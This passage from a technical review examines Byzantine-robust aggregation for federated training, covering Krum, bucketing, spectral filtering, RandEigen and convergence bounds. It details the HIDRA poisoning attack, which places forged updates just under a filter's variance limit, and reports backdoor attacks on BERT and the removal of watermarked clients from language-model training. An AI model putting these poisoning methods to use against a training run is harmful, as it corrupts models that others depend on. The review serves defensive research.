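With 100 participants and κ = 6.6 (the upper bound for Krum), this is 6.8 for ten attackers, which is no improvement, and 0.6 for one attacker. Results in practice can be better than the bound. When Egger and Bitar had attackers train on false labels, mixing substantially improved the results of Krum and MultiKrum.

Bucketing shuffles the participants, splits them into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This is median-of-means with participants instead of samples. Averaging in groups of two halves the variance, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so ten attackers among 100 participants can corrupt ten of the 50 groups, which doubles the corrupt share. For filtering, the two effects cancel because its error scales with σ√ε, which stays the same. Bucketing does help rules such as Krum and the median, which do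 badly when honest vectors are scattered or skewed.

Neither technique can distinguish an honest minority from attackers who imitate one. Suppose ten phones train a keyboard model that currently predicts the spelling "color". Eight owners use American spelling, and their gradients in the relevant direction are 1. The other two use British spelling, and their gradients are −4, larger in magnitude because the model fits their data badly. The correct average is 0 if all ten are honest, but 1 if the two are attackers pretending to prefer "colour". The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

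With f = 2, mixing leaves the eight American phones at 1 and moves the other two to

(2 × (−4) + 6 × 1)/8 = −0.25.

The median of the mixtures is 1. Bucketing in pairs puts the British phones in at most two of the five groups, so the median is again 1. Both methods give the right answer if the two phones are hostile, but if they are not, their owners have no influence on the result.

Tripathi and colleagues found a similar problem when attackers relabelled every image as the next class and otherwise trained normally. The forged updates could lie along the same directions as honest ones, so a defence based on detecting unusual directions had little advantage over simpler rules. A server can do better with outside information. One defence, FLTrust, computes a gradient on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to participants whose updates agree with it. In the keyboard example, this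 would help the British owners only if the trusted data included British spelling, and collecting such data partly defeats the purpose of leaving it on people's phones.

### What remains to be measured

The gradients of small image networks seem to have finite variance at ordinary batch sizes, but their variance is not equal in all directions. When participants hold very different data, it is unrealistic to assume that the honest participants' gradients form a single tight group. For language models with billions of parameters, the studies above do not establish how large the variance of the full gradient can be in any one direction, or how heavy the tails of single-example gradients are.

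The first gap looks possible to close. The non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance of 512 gradients can be calculated from a 512 × 512 table of their dot products, and a dot product over a whole network is the sum of the dot products over its weight matrices. Repeating Liu and colleagues' method for every matrix and adding up the dot products would therefore cover the full model. With 512 gradients, this could distinguish an effective dimension of 4 from one in the hundreds, enough to decide between the top and bottom of the filtering figures at 20% corruption.

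## Running strong aggregators on networks with millions of parameters

The argument's third premise is that a trainer can compute the robust estimate at every training step. Filtering looks slow because each round requires finding the direction of largest variance. The textbook method builds the covariance matrix, which has d² entries for vectors of d coordinates, and then extracts the direction with work proportional to d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core when d is 10,000. For a small image network with 320,000 parameters, the same method would take about 57 days to find one direction, and the matrix would fill 400 gigabytes.

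### Splitting vectors into chunks

Existing implementations avoid this by cutting every vector into chunks, usually of 1,000 coordinates. The server filters the first 1,000 coordinates of all the vectors, then the next 1,000, and so on, and joins the results into one vector. Zhu and colleagues published such an implementation in 2023. According to Choudhary and colleagues, it completely stopped the earlier attacks on overall accuracy.

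Chunking brings back the dependence on d. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks. If an attacker can shift the average by b in each of them, the shifts combine to

√(320 × b²) = √320 × b ≈ 18b.

For a network with 1.7 million parameters, the factor is 41. The coordinate-wise median fails for the same reason, since it in effect uses chunks of one coordinate.

Larger chunks are safer but slower. Lee and colleagues timed each training step at about 35 seconds with chunks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000. Using the larger chunks makes each step take 7.5 times as long but divides the attacker's factor by only √5, or about 2.2.

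### The HIDRA attack

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HIDRA to exploit chunking. The filter they attacked stops when no direction within a chunk has a variance above √20, or about 4.5, times the largest honest variance σ². In each chunk, the attacker computes the mean of the honest vectors and puts all its own vectors at a single point on the opposite side of that mean from where the honest update is heading, as far out as the limit allows. When the attacker controls 20% of the vectors, that point is about 4.5σ from the mean, so the average moves by

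0.2 × 4.5σ = 0.9σ.

The filter finds no excess variance and removes nothing. The shift comes to about 16σ over 320 chunks. The bias the researchers measured in the tenth round of training matched their formula almost exactly, growing with √d.

The experiments used networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The first two networks had 320,000 parameters and the third had 1.7 million. Of the 100 clients, which had similar data, 20 were malicious. The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks had little effect. A second strong aggregator, No-Regret, lost as much accuracy as the filter on the two smaller networks, but was too slow to test on CIFAR-10.

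The attacker does not have to see the honest vectors. In another test, the malicious clients estimated the honest mean from the updates they would have sent if honest. This attack on the filter still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but by only 26 on CIFAR-10.

The effect of a smaller attack depended on the dataset. With 5% of clients malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points, about as much as with 20%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a little over 20 points with 10% of clients malicious. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, most of the drop occurred only as the malicious share rose from 10% to 20%.

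HIDRA's forged vectors are all identical, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not stealthy. Adding a little random noise to each vector would disguise the duplicates.

The tests also showed that an attack can slow training even if it doesn't move the average. The filter removed every forged vector in one older attack, but it removed them one at a time and had to find a new direction after each removal. Training became so slow that the researchers stopped after 20 rounds.

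### A cheaper way to find the direction

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is "fundamental" to strong aggregation. They construct a dataset of Gaussian vectors and two equal groups of corrupt vectors, placed at distance √d in perpendicular directions. They prove that a fast strong aggregator could be used to find this dataset's direction of largest variance quickly. The difference between the plain mean and the robust mean points towards the corrupt vectors, which identifies them. This gives the direction of largest variance, because that direction runs approximately from one corrupt group to the other.

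Strong aggregators can find the direction of largest variance quickly, without building the covariance matrix. Power iteration, a standard method, starts from a random direction, takes the dot product of every vector with it, and adds up the vectors using those dot products as weights. The sum gives a better direction, and the method repeats. Each pass takes about 2·n·d multiplications for n vectors with d coordinates. In the constructed dataset with ε = 0.2, the second-largest variance is about 0.8 times the largest, so each pass shrinks the unwanted part of the direction by about a fifth, and almost none of it remains after forty passes.

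When n is much smaller than d, the server can also find the direction of largest variance exactly. Once it has subtracted the mean, that direction is a weighted sum of the resulting vectors, so the server only has to find n weights rather than d coordinates. It can compute these weights from the n-by-n table of dot products between the vectors. Filling in the table takes about n²d multiplications. For 100 vectors with 320,000 coordinates that is 3.2 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle easily, while d³ is ten million times larger. Choudhary and colleagues state in two footnotes that approximate methods take on the order of n²d operations.

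Splitting the vectors into chunks does not harm this method, because the server can read 1,000 coordinates at a time and add up the resulting tables. When the filter removes a vector, the server deletes that vector's row and column from the summed table. It does not need to read the long vectors again until it computes the final average.

Any server that can run Krum can also run this filter. Krum needs the distance between every pair of vectors, which also takes time proportional to n²d, and the table of distances contains the same information about the variance as the table of dot products. With a fixed number of participants, the exact filter's running time is linear in d. In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues called methods based on the directions of largest variance impractical for models with a billion parameters, because their running time usually grows at least as fast as d², and proposed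 a faster version of Bulyan whose running time is also linear in d.

Computing the table takes far fewer operations than training. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If 100 participants process 10,000 tokens each, training takes about six million operations per parameter. The table takes 20,000, or about 0.3% as many.

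Filtering the gradients of individual training examples is harder. With 4,096 text sequences of 1,000 tokens each, building the table takes about as much computation as training. Storing 4,096 separate gradients for a model with a billion parameters would also take 16 terabytes. Ordinary training avoids this storage by adding gradients together as it computes them.

Methods whose running time grows almost linearly in both n and d could help here, and two date from 2019. One, by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, takes time of order nd/ε⁶, but the factor 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1, and Choudhary and colleagues knew of no solver fast enough for the method's central step. The other is quantum entropy scoring, which Anderson and Phillips later ran on samples with up to about 2,000 dimensions. The premise that a trainer can run a strong aggregator is therefore safe for a hundred participants, but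 less certain for thousands of separate examples.

### Whether removing the chunks is enough

An exact filter on whole vectors might not stop an attack like HIDRA. The factor of 18 depends on the assumption that the largest honest variance is no greater in the whole vector than in a single chunk, which is unrealistic with only 100 clients.

Suppose the honest vectors have 320,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and are split into 320 chunks of 1,000 coordinates. For 100 such vectors, the formula for small samples gives a largest variance of about 17 within a chunk and about 3,300 in the whole vector. At ε = 0.2, filtering's bound σ√ε is then 1.9 for each chunk, or 33 for all 320 together, compared with 26 for the whole vector. Chunking makes the bound only 1.3 times larger because, with so few vectors, the whole-vector bound already grows with √d.

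If the honest vectors vary only along one direction that runs through every chunk, chunking does not change the bound. The full factor of 18 appears only when there are far more vectors than parameters and they vary equally in every direction. The stopping rule is therefore important, because an attacker can use a fixed variance limit to work out how far out to place its vectors.

### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HIDRA, proposed RandEigen, a four-step aggregator that removes both the chunks and the fixed limit.

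1. Compress each vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. Every compressed coordinate is a random weighted sum of all d original ones.
2. Use power iteration to find the direction of largest variance among the compressed vectors.
3. Remove each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction. The farthest vector always goes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, then average the original vectors that remain.

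The compressed vector has ln(d)/γ² coordinates, where γ is the permitted distortion of distances. With γ = 0.1, this gives about 1,250 coordinates for an image network with 260,000 parameters and 1,870 for BERT, a language model with about 134 million. Each compressed coordinate combines all the coordinates of the original vector, so a shift that an attacker spreads thinly over hundreds of chunks remains detectable.

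The largest variance counts as stable when it changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds. The algorithm also stops after 2εn rounds, or when it has removed a fraction 5ε of the vectors. It does not need the honest variance in advance, but the user must supply ε.

In the tests below, 20% of the clients carried out HIDRA. The tests used 100 clients for the image networks and 20 for BERT, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

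| Task | Plain mean, no attack | Plain mean, attack | Chunked filter, attack | RandEigen, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Lee and colleagues report similar results with up to a third of the clients malicious. They found that the defence failed above that fraction.

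They also tried older attacks, including backdoors. An attack on BERT's word embeddings succeeded every time against the plain mean, but only 6.6% of the time against RandEigen and 9.1% against the chunked filter. On MNIST, a targeted attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 30% with the chunked filter and 10% with RandEigen. In most other tests with older attacks, the two defences did about equally well.

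RandEigen drops both the chunks and the fixed limit, so these results do not show which change stopped HIDRA. Filtering whole vectors with a fixed limit, using the table of dot products, would separate the two effects. These attacks were also designed against other defences. Lee and colleagues say that HIDRA fails partly because it is fitted too closely to fixed limits, so their tests provide little evidence about an attacker who knows how RandEigen works.

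### How fast RandEigen is

On MNIST, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per training step and the chunked filter took 38 seconds. Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first strong aggregator with a nearly linear running time, but the two methods from 2019 had already achieved this.

The timings for BERT are less reliable. Three of the times for the older defences are identical, to the hundredth of a second, to times in the MNIST results. Without an attack, RandEigen took 2.5 seconds on the image network but only 1.6 on BERT, although 20 BERT updates contain about 100 times as many numbers as 100 updates of the image network. Fixed overheads on the smaller task could explain some of that, but the figures are weak evidence of how running time grows with network size.

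Compression is also unnecessary for so few clients. Multiplying by a dense random matrix takes n × d × k multiplications, where k is the compressed length. With 100 clients and k = 1,250, that is more than 12 times the work of computing the exact table of dot products, and with the 20 BERT clients it is more than 90 times. Random projection saves work only when there are more vectors than compressed coordinates, as when a trainer filters thousands of individual examples.

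### What the guarantee permits

For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues prove that RandEigen's bias is, in expectation, at most

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × σ,

where σ² is again the largest directional variance of the honest sample. The formula does not contain d, but its value is large. At ε = 0.05 it is 188σ, while the usual bound for filtering is 0.22σ before constants. For a network with 320,000 parameters, even the trimmed mean's bound of √(εd) is smaller, at 126σ, again before constants.

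The bound also gets worse as the attacker controls fewer vectors, rising to about 900σ at ε = 0.01. An attacker with fewer vectors cannot do more harm, so this must be a weakness of the proof, not the algorithm. Lee and colleagues describe the bias as near-optimal, but this is true only in the sense that the bound does not depend on d when ε is fixed. The bound limits only the average error, so it allows occasional large errors, which matters in a training run with thousands of steps.

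Two steps in the proof are weak at realistic sizes. The first is compression, which should keep a vector's removal probability within 0.11 of its exact value. The proof only bounds the probability of failure at 8/d^0.225, which is up to 48% for the image network and 12% for BERT.

The second concerns the stopping rule. Lee and colleagues need to show that the largest variance keeps falling as long as the bias is large, but their argument neglects a term of relative size 1/n. For 100 clients that term is 1%, a thousand times larger than the changes the rule tests for.

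Deleting vectors can fail to reduce the largest variance. Suppose 80 honest vectors have 320,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, and 20 forged vectors all lie 140 from the true mean in the same direction. The forged vectors produce a variance of about 3,100, but the honest ones produce about 3,300 by chance. The filter therefore responds to the variance from the honest vectors and deletes mostly those. Each remaining vector then contributes a larger share of the variance, so the largest variance rises and the algorithm continues.

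At ε = 0.2 the algorithm can run for 40 rounds. The limit on removals gives no protection, because 5ε is 1, which lets the filter remove every vector. If it removes just one honest vector per round, the forged share grows from 20% to a third, and the shift in the average from 28 to 47. The theorem does not cover ε = 0.2, although the main experiments used it. Real gradients usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so it would take an experiment to show how well this attack works in practice.

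### Compression for Krum and similar rules

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use random projection to speed up Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. The server compresses the vectors, runs the chosen rule on the compressed versions to obtain a weight for each participant, and applies the weights to the full vectors. It can draw a new random matrix in every round so that attackers cannot prepare for it. Most of the matrix's entries can be zero, which reduces computation. The method does not suit the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because projection mixes the coordinates that those rules process separately.

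To guarantee that squared lengths change by at most a fraction γ, with a failure probability of p, the compressed length for n participants must be at least

(18/γ²) × (n + 2 ln(2/p)).

For 100 participants, γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the vectors need about 8,000 coordinates, and the bound on the squared error triples. With γ = 0.1, the bound rises by only 22%, but the vectors need about 199,000 coordinates. That would be a large reduction for a network with a billion parameters but not for one with 320,000.

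Compression makes these rules easier to run, but it does not make them strong aggregators. Their guarantee still bounds the squared error only by a multiple of the honest vectors' total variance, so the permitted bias can still grow with √d.

### Language models

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, ran RandEigen on larger models. They fine-tuned Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters across 30 simulated clients. Some clients trained on text that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that they could later prove the model had learned from their data. The server used RandEigen to remove those clients' updates and erase the evidence, rather than to stop an attack.

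When two of the 30 clients used watermarked text, plain averaging left a clear trace in the 410-million-parameter model, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on one dataset. With RandEigen, the p-value was 0.61, which is no evidence of the watermark. The model's loss hardly changed, from 2.8024 to 2.8026. The largest increase in loss in any of the main tests was 0.34%, in the smaller model.

In tests on the smaller model with two, five and nine watermarking clients, between 48% and 54% of the clients RandEigen removed were clean. Given the share of watermarking clients that survived, this implies that it removed about 4, 10 and 16 clients per round of training. The algorithm's limits of 2εn filtering rounds are 4, 10 and 18. These totals are consistent with the filter removing about one client at a time and usually running to its limit instead of stopping when the variance settled.

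In another test, every client trained on machine-written text and the watermark did not distort that text, so the watermarking clients were not outliers. RandEigen still removed about 40% of the watermarking clients, and 93% of all the clients it removed were clean. If two of the 30 clients used a watermark, removing clients at random would give nearly the same percentage of clean clients among those removed.

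Losing that many honest updates did little harm because the clean clients all had similar data. If only one or two clients had held text in a rare language, the filter could have removed their updates just as readily. The watermarking clients also did not try to evade the filter, so the experiment tested how well the filter scales more than how secure it is.

Open training projects have trained far larger models. Lidin and colleagues trained a language model with 72 billion parameters, about 175 times as many as the larger Pythia model, but their method of scoring and scaling updates does not give the guarantee of a strong aggregator.

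The arithmetic of an exact filter would be manageable at that size. With 20 participants, computing the dot products between all their updates would take about 29 trillion multiplications, or a few seconds at most on a modern AI chip. The 20 updates would fill 2.9 terabytes at two bytes per number, so the server would probably spend more time reading them than calculating.

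## From a robust average at each step to a trained model

Even a strong aggregator leaves a small bias at every step, and training takes thousands of steps. The argument's fourth premise is that these errors do not build up and spoil the final model. This has been proved for bowl-shaped losses. For neural networks, the theorems guarantee only that training passes through a point where the gradient is small, and the model at such a point can be useless.

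### Bowl-shaped losses

Prasad and colleagues analysed gradient descent with a robust estimate in place of the gradient. They assume that the curvature of the expected loss lies between two positive numbers, m and L, in every direction. With a step size of η = 2/(m + L), a step along the exact gradient multiplies the distance to the best parameters by at most

ρ = (L − m)/(L + m),

which is less than 1. If the estimate has a bias of b, the step can add up to ηb to that distance. The distance D_t after t steps therefore satisfies

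D_{t+1} ≤ ρ·D_t + ηb,

and repeating this gives

D_t ≤ ρ^t·D_0 + ηb/(1 − ρ).

The last term simplifies to b/m. (The published theorem leaves out the η, which only loosens the bound when η is at most 1.)

Take m = 1 and L = 3, so that η and ρ are both 0.5, and let b be 0.45, which is filtering's bound when σ = 1 and 20% of the vectors are corrupt. Each step halves the distance to the best point and then adds at most 0.225. Starting from 10, the bound falls to 5.2, 2.8, 1.6 and 1.0 in the first four steps, and to 0.46 after ten. Over 1,000 steps the attacker's pushes can total 225, but the curvature shrinks the effect of earlier pushes at every step, so the parameters end up no more than 0.45 from the best point.

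The parameters stop where the slope of the bowl balances the attack. In the flattest direction this happens at distance b/m, and the excess loss is at most b²/(2m), so one nearly flat direction can greatly increase both. If m were 0.01 instead of 1, the final distance could be 45, and the excess loss could be 10 instead of 0.1.

The bias can also depend on the current parameters. In linear regression, honest gradients spread out more when the model is far from the best one, because its prediction errors are larger. Prasad and colleagues allow a bias of aD + b at distance D from the best parameters. The final distance is then at most b/(m − a), provided a is smaller than m. For linear regression with unlimited data, their theorem requires ε to be below a constant times (m/L)²/log d. In their simulations, training slowed as the corrupt share rose, and when the share was high enough, training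 never left its starting point.

In simulations with 1,000 examples per parameter and 10% of the data corrupt, the error of their method did not grow with d, while the error of every other method they tried did. They also used the method to reconstruct photographs of faces partly hidden by random blocks, fitting only 20 coefficients. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.05 for the best possible fit.

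The proof uses a fresh batch of data at every step. If a trainer reuses examples, the current parameters already depend on them, so their gradients are no longer independent samples. Su and Xu avoid this problem by proving that their filtered gradient is accurate at all parameter values at once. After a number of rounds proportional to log N, their error is of order

√(q/N) + √(d/N),

where N is the total number of examples and q is the number of Byzantine participants. The second term is there even without an attack. Since q is normally far smaller than d, the attackers add little, even if they control different machines in each round. But this is the theorem that can require on the order of d² examples.

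### Filtering after training

*Sever* avoids the question of how errors accumulate across steps, because it filters only after a training run has finished, when the average gradient of the remaining examples is close to zero. Once the filter detects no excess variance, that average is within order σ√ε of the true gradient, so the true gradient must be small too.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this works with probability at least 9/10, even if the loss is not convex. The proof assumes that the uncorrupted gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction at every possible setting of the parameters, because nobody knows beforehand where training will end. If the loss is convex, a small gradient also means that the loss is close to its minimum. If the curvature is at least m, the excess loss is of order εσ²/m.

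The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) compares the two approaches. Robust gradient descent is usually slow because it computes gradients on the full dataset at each step. *Sever* may in theory have to retrain the model about d times, although a few rounds seem to be enough in practice. For a large network, even a few complete training runs would take a lot of compute.

The experiments in *Sever* used linear models. For spam filtering, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each, and tried 96 variants of a poisoning attack. For drug discovery, they used ridge regression to predict the activity of compounds from 410 features, under an attack designed to make the model predict zero for every compound. Their six baselines included training with no defence and deleting examples with a large loss or gradient.

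| Task | Corrupt share | Error without corruption | *Sever* | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

On the drug data, most baselines did worse than deleting nothing, because they removed mainly honest examples.

With 3% of the emails corrupt, *Sever*'s error reached 13.5% under the worst attacks. The filter missed some planted emails because the model already classified them correctly, so their gradients were zero. After the filter removed other planted emails, the model changed and misclassified the ones it had missed, which made them stand out. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less. A network has far more ways to fit planted examples, so many more of them could escape a filter that relies on its final gradients.

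These results do not test the theorem closely. The experiments deleted a fixed share of examples in a fixed number of rounds, without using the theorem's stopping rule. The theorem for this kind of classifier also requires at least on the order of d/ε examples, which is about 510,000 emails at ε = 0.01. *Sever* helped with less than a hundredth of that number.

### What a small gradient guarantees for a network

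A network's loss has no single lowest point that pulls the parameters back from everywhere. One can still limit the gradient. Suppose that the curvature of the loss F never exceeds L in size, the step size is 1/L and the bias is at most b. Then each step changes the loss by at most

(b² − ‖∇F‖²)/(2L).

The loss must fall whenever the gradient is longer than the bias. Since it cannot fall for ever, the average of ‖∇F‖² over T steps is at most

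2L(F_start − F_min)/T + b².

A classifier with ten classes typically starts with a loss of about 2.3. With that loss, L = 10, b = 0.45 and 10,000 steps, the first term is at most 0.005 and the second is 0.20, so at some step the gradient's length is at most 0.46. More training shrinks only the first term, so this bound on the gradient's length can't fall below b.

A model can have a gradient of zero and still be very inaccurate. If all the weights of a digit classifier with one hidden layer are zero, it gives every image the same scores. If the ten digits are also equally common, its gradient is exactly zero and its accuracy is 10%.

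Errors can also build up below the floor. Suppose that the gradient has length 0.3 over a long stretch and an attacker produces a bias of 0.45 in the opposite direction. Every step then goes uphill. With a step size of 0.01, the loss rises by 0.45 over 1,000 steps, whereas honest training would have lowered it by 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bias never exceeds its bound and the gradient is always shorter than 0.45. Experiments would have to show how often real networks have such slopes.

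Theorems of this kind guarantee little more for ordinary training, where b is zero, and networks usually train well anyway. But the errors in ordinary training are mostly random, whereas an attacker pushes steadily in one direction.

A robust average at each step also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new examples, because a model can fit its training data well and still generalise badly. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt generalisation more than data poisoning does.

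### Why disagreement among honest participants sets a floor

Larger batches and momentum reduce sampling noise, but not the disagreement between participants who hold different data. Let G² be the average squared distance of the honest participants' full gradients from their mean, and let f of the n participants be Byzantine. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient shorter than

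(G/2) × √(f/(n − 2f)).

A model with one parameter, w, shows why. Eight of ten participants send gradients of the loss w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the other two send gradients of (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. If those two are the attackers, the best value of w is 0. If two of the eight are the attackers instead, the honest participants are six whose loss is lowest at 0 and two whose loss is lowest at 1, so the best value is 0.25.

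As in the keyboard example, the server cannot distinguish the two cases, so its answer must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. In the second case G is 0.43, and the formula gives exactly 0.125. Training for longer doesn't help, because the attackers can keep up the pretence throughout.

Disagreement may also grow with the gradient. If the average squared distance can be as large as G² + B²‖∇F‖², no algorithm can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share exceeds 1/(2 + B²), which is 10% when B² = 8.

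Gaucher and colleagues show that gradient descent nearly reaches the lower bound on excess loss when the loss is bowl-shaped. They treat the aggregator's output as an inexact gradient, which lets them apply existing theorems. Their best rule is a version of centred clipping that sets its own clipping distance. For 100 participants of whom 10 are Byzantine, and with B = 0, it guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.29 G²/m. This is 18 times the lower bound of 0.016 G²/m, but both grow in proportion to G².

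Faster methods can be more fragile. Accelerated gradient descent takes roughly √(L/m) steps instead of L/m, but its known guarantees require the error to be a smaller fraction of the gradient. In the worst case that Gaucher and colleagues consider, with a curvature ratio L/m of 100 and ignoring constants, plain gradient descent tolerates 1% of participants being Byzantine, their accelerated method 0.1%, and an earlier accelerated method 0.001%.

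### How the usual definition conceals the dimension

None of these formulas contains d, because G² is a total variance. The standard definition of a robust aggregator in distributed learning, from Allouah and colleagues, limits the squared bias to κ times the total variance. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that this definition "obfuscates the dependency on the dimension". This is why, in the earlier example with a million coordinates, even a rule with the smallest possible κ could have a bias of 354.

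The proof of the lower bound does not justify so large a floor for such data, because its worst cases, like the example above, are one-dimensional. Gaucher and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which limits the squared bias to κ times the largest directional variance (the operator norm of the covariance matrix). A version of filtering that does not require the honest variance as an input satisfies this definition with κ of order f/(n − 2f). They point out a possible gain of √d when the variance is equal in all directions.

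As before, the gain is much smaller with few participants. With 90 honest participants, the gradients span at most 89 directions around their mean, so the permitted bias shrinks by a factor of at most √89, or about 9.4. The theorem that extends the second definition to a trained model also assumes that every participant's loss is convex.

### Losses that become steeper

The assumption that curvature never exceeds a fixed L is doubtful for networks, whose curvature often rises with the gradient. Even x⁴ violates it, since its curvature, 12x², grows without bound. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) allows the curvature to be as large as L₀ plus L₁ times the length of the gradient. The server aggregates the participants' momentum vectors with a robust rule, then divides the result by its length. The trainer therefore chooses the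 length of every step, and a steep region cannot make it longer.

They prove that the smallest expected gradient length over K steps is at most 4κζ plus terms that shrink like K^(−1/4). Here ζ measures the disagreement between participants, as G does above. If all participants have the same data distribution, ζ is 0 and the bound approaches 0 as K grows.

Their κ bounds the bias as a multiple of the honest vectors' average distance from their mean, with neither quantity squared. Under this definition, κ is at least one half even with one attacker. Suppose that 99 participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is forged, the honest vectors agree exactly, so the rule has to return 0. If one of the zeros is forged instead, the rule receives the same vectors and still returns 0. But the honest mean is now 1/99 and the average distance from it is about 2/99, so the error is about half that distance.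 The guaranteed floor is therefore never below 2ζ, even though the general lower bound shrinks as the share of attackers falls.

The terms that shrink can also start very large. One of them is 4κσ/K^(1/4), where σ² is the total variance of a participant's sampling noise. For a million coordinates, each with variance 1, σ is 1,000. Even with κ = 0.5, this term takes 160,000 steps to fall to 100, the length of the gradient in the earlier example, and 1.6 billion steps to fall to 10.

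Bolatov and colleagues tested the method with 20 participants, three of them Byzantine, on a digit classifier with about 109,000 parameters. Each participant had data for only a few of the digits. When the attackers reversed their gradients, the method reached 86% accuracy, compared with 77 to 82% for momentum without normalisation. It had no clear advantage against attackers who used false labels or who imitated honest participants before attacking. The researchers also trained a language model with about 400,000 parameters on Shakespeare. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from over 60 to between 10 and 11 under several attacks, including the small shift in every parameter from *A Little Is Enough*. The aggregators were Krum and two kinds of median, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, so the tests did not include a strong aggregator.

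### Removing attackers and using clean data

A trainer could also avoid the error floor by identifying the attackers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* for machines that communicate with their neighbours rather than through a central server.

Training begins with an existing robust method. Each machine then splits some held-out data in two and sends a gradient for each half, and its neighbours use these gradients to score it. The remaining machines cut their links to suspicious ones and train with ordinary averaging. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can converge at the usual rate for training without attackers, with no floor on the error.

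The proof assumes that honest machines all draw data from one distribution and that each Byzantine machine's data comes from a different one. It doesn't cover an attacker who behaves honestly until the check is over. If honest machines draw from different distributions, the check could also cut off an honest minority.

Clean data gives the server information that the attackers do not control. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use a small clean dataset in a method that works even when most participants are Byzantine. Zhao and Wan (2023) set out its steps in an earlier paper of the same title:

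1. Filter the participants' gradients until only a few directions have a large variance.
2. Within those directions, use the average gradient of the clean examples.
3. In all other directions, use the average of the participants' remaining gradients.

Filtering alone cannot work when attackers are the majority, because they can form several clusters that each look as plausible as the honest one. But they can do this only in directions where the clusters are far apart, which are the directions of large variance. In those directions, we can use the clean data to identify the honest cluster.

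Clean data is also too noisy to use by itself. In the example with a million coordinates, the average of 100 clean gradients would be about 100 from the true mean. If only 20 directions are suspicious and the clean data is used only in those, it contributes an error of about √(20/100) = 0.45. Earlier methods that used clean data to accept or reject whole gradients have error bounds that grow with √d. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove a bound for their method that doesn't have the √d factor and is optimal up to constants, although the sampling noise in the participants' gradients remains.

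The attackers must not see the clean data. Suppose the true mean is 1.0 and the clean sample's mean is 1.2. Attackers who know the sample's mean and control half of the participants can reflect the honest gradients about it to form a second cluster around 1.4. Both clusters are then 0.2 from the sample's mean, so comparing them with the clean data does not reveal which one is honest.

The clean data also has to resemble honest participants' data, as the trusted data did in the keyboard example. *Bant* (2025) states this assumption for a related defence, which evaluates participants with a trial loss on the server's own samples.

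### Single neurons

A more direct approach would be to prove that a robust method finds good parameters for a network, without going through the gradient. Researchers have proved this for very simple models, such as a single neuron, which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. With a sigmoid function and the usual loss, fitting the neuron is logistic regression, a convex problem covered by Prasad and colleagues' theorem. With unlimited data, the distance between their method's estimate and the true weights is of order √(ε log d). When they planted examples with reversed labels and very large inputs, ordinary logistic regression misclassified almost everything in high dimensions, while their method's error rose only gradually with ε.

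Other neurons are harder to train. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and its squared loss is generally not convex. If the sum is negative for every training example, the neuron outputs 0 for all of them and its gradient is 0, even if those outputs are wrong.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a guarantee for a single neuron when an attacker corrupts the labels and the data comes from several groups whose proportions may change. The learned weights ŵ satisfy

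‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C × OPT + τ,

where w* is the target, OPT measures how badly even the best neuron fits the corrupted labels, and τ is an accuracy that the user chooses. The constant C does not depend on the number of inputs d or on the number of groups. The algorithm is efficient, and needs on the order of d/τ² examples from each group. For an image with 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, that is about 78,000 per group, before constants and logarithms.

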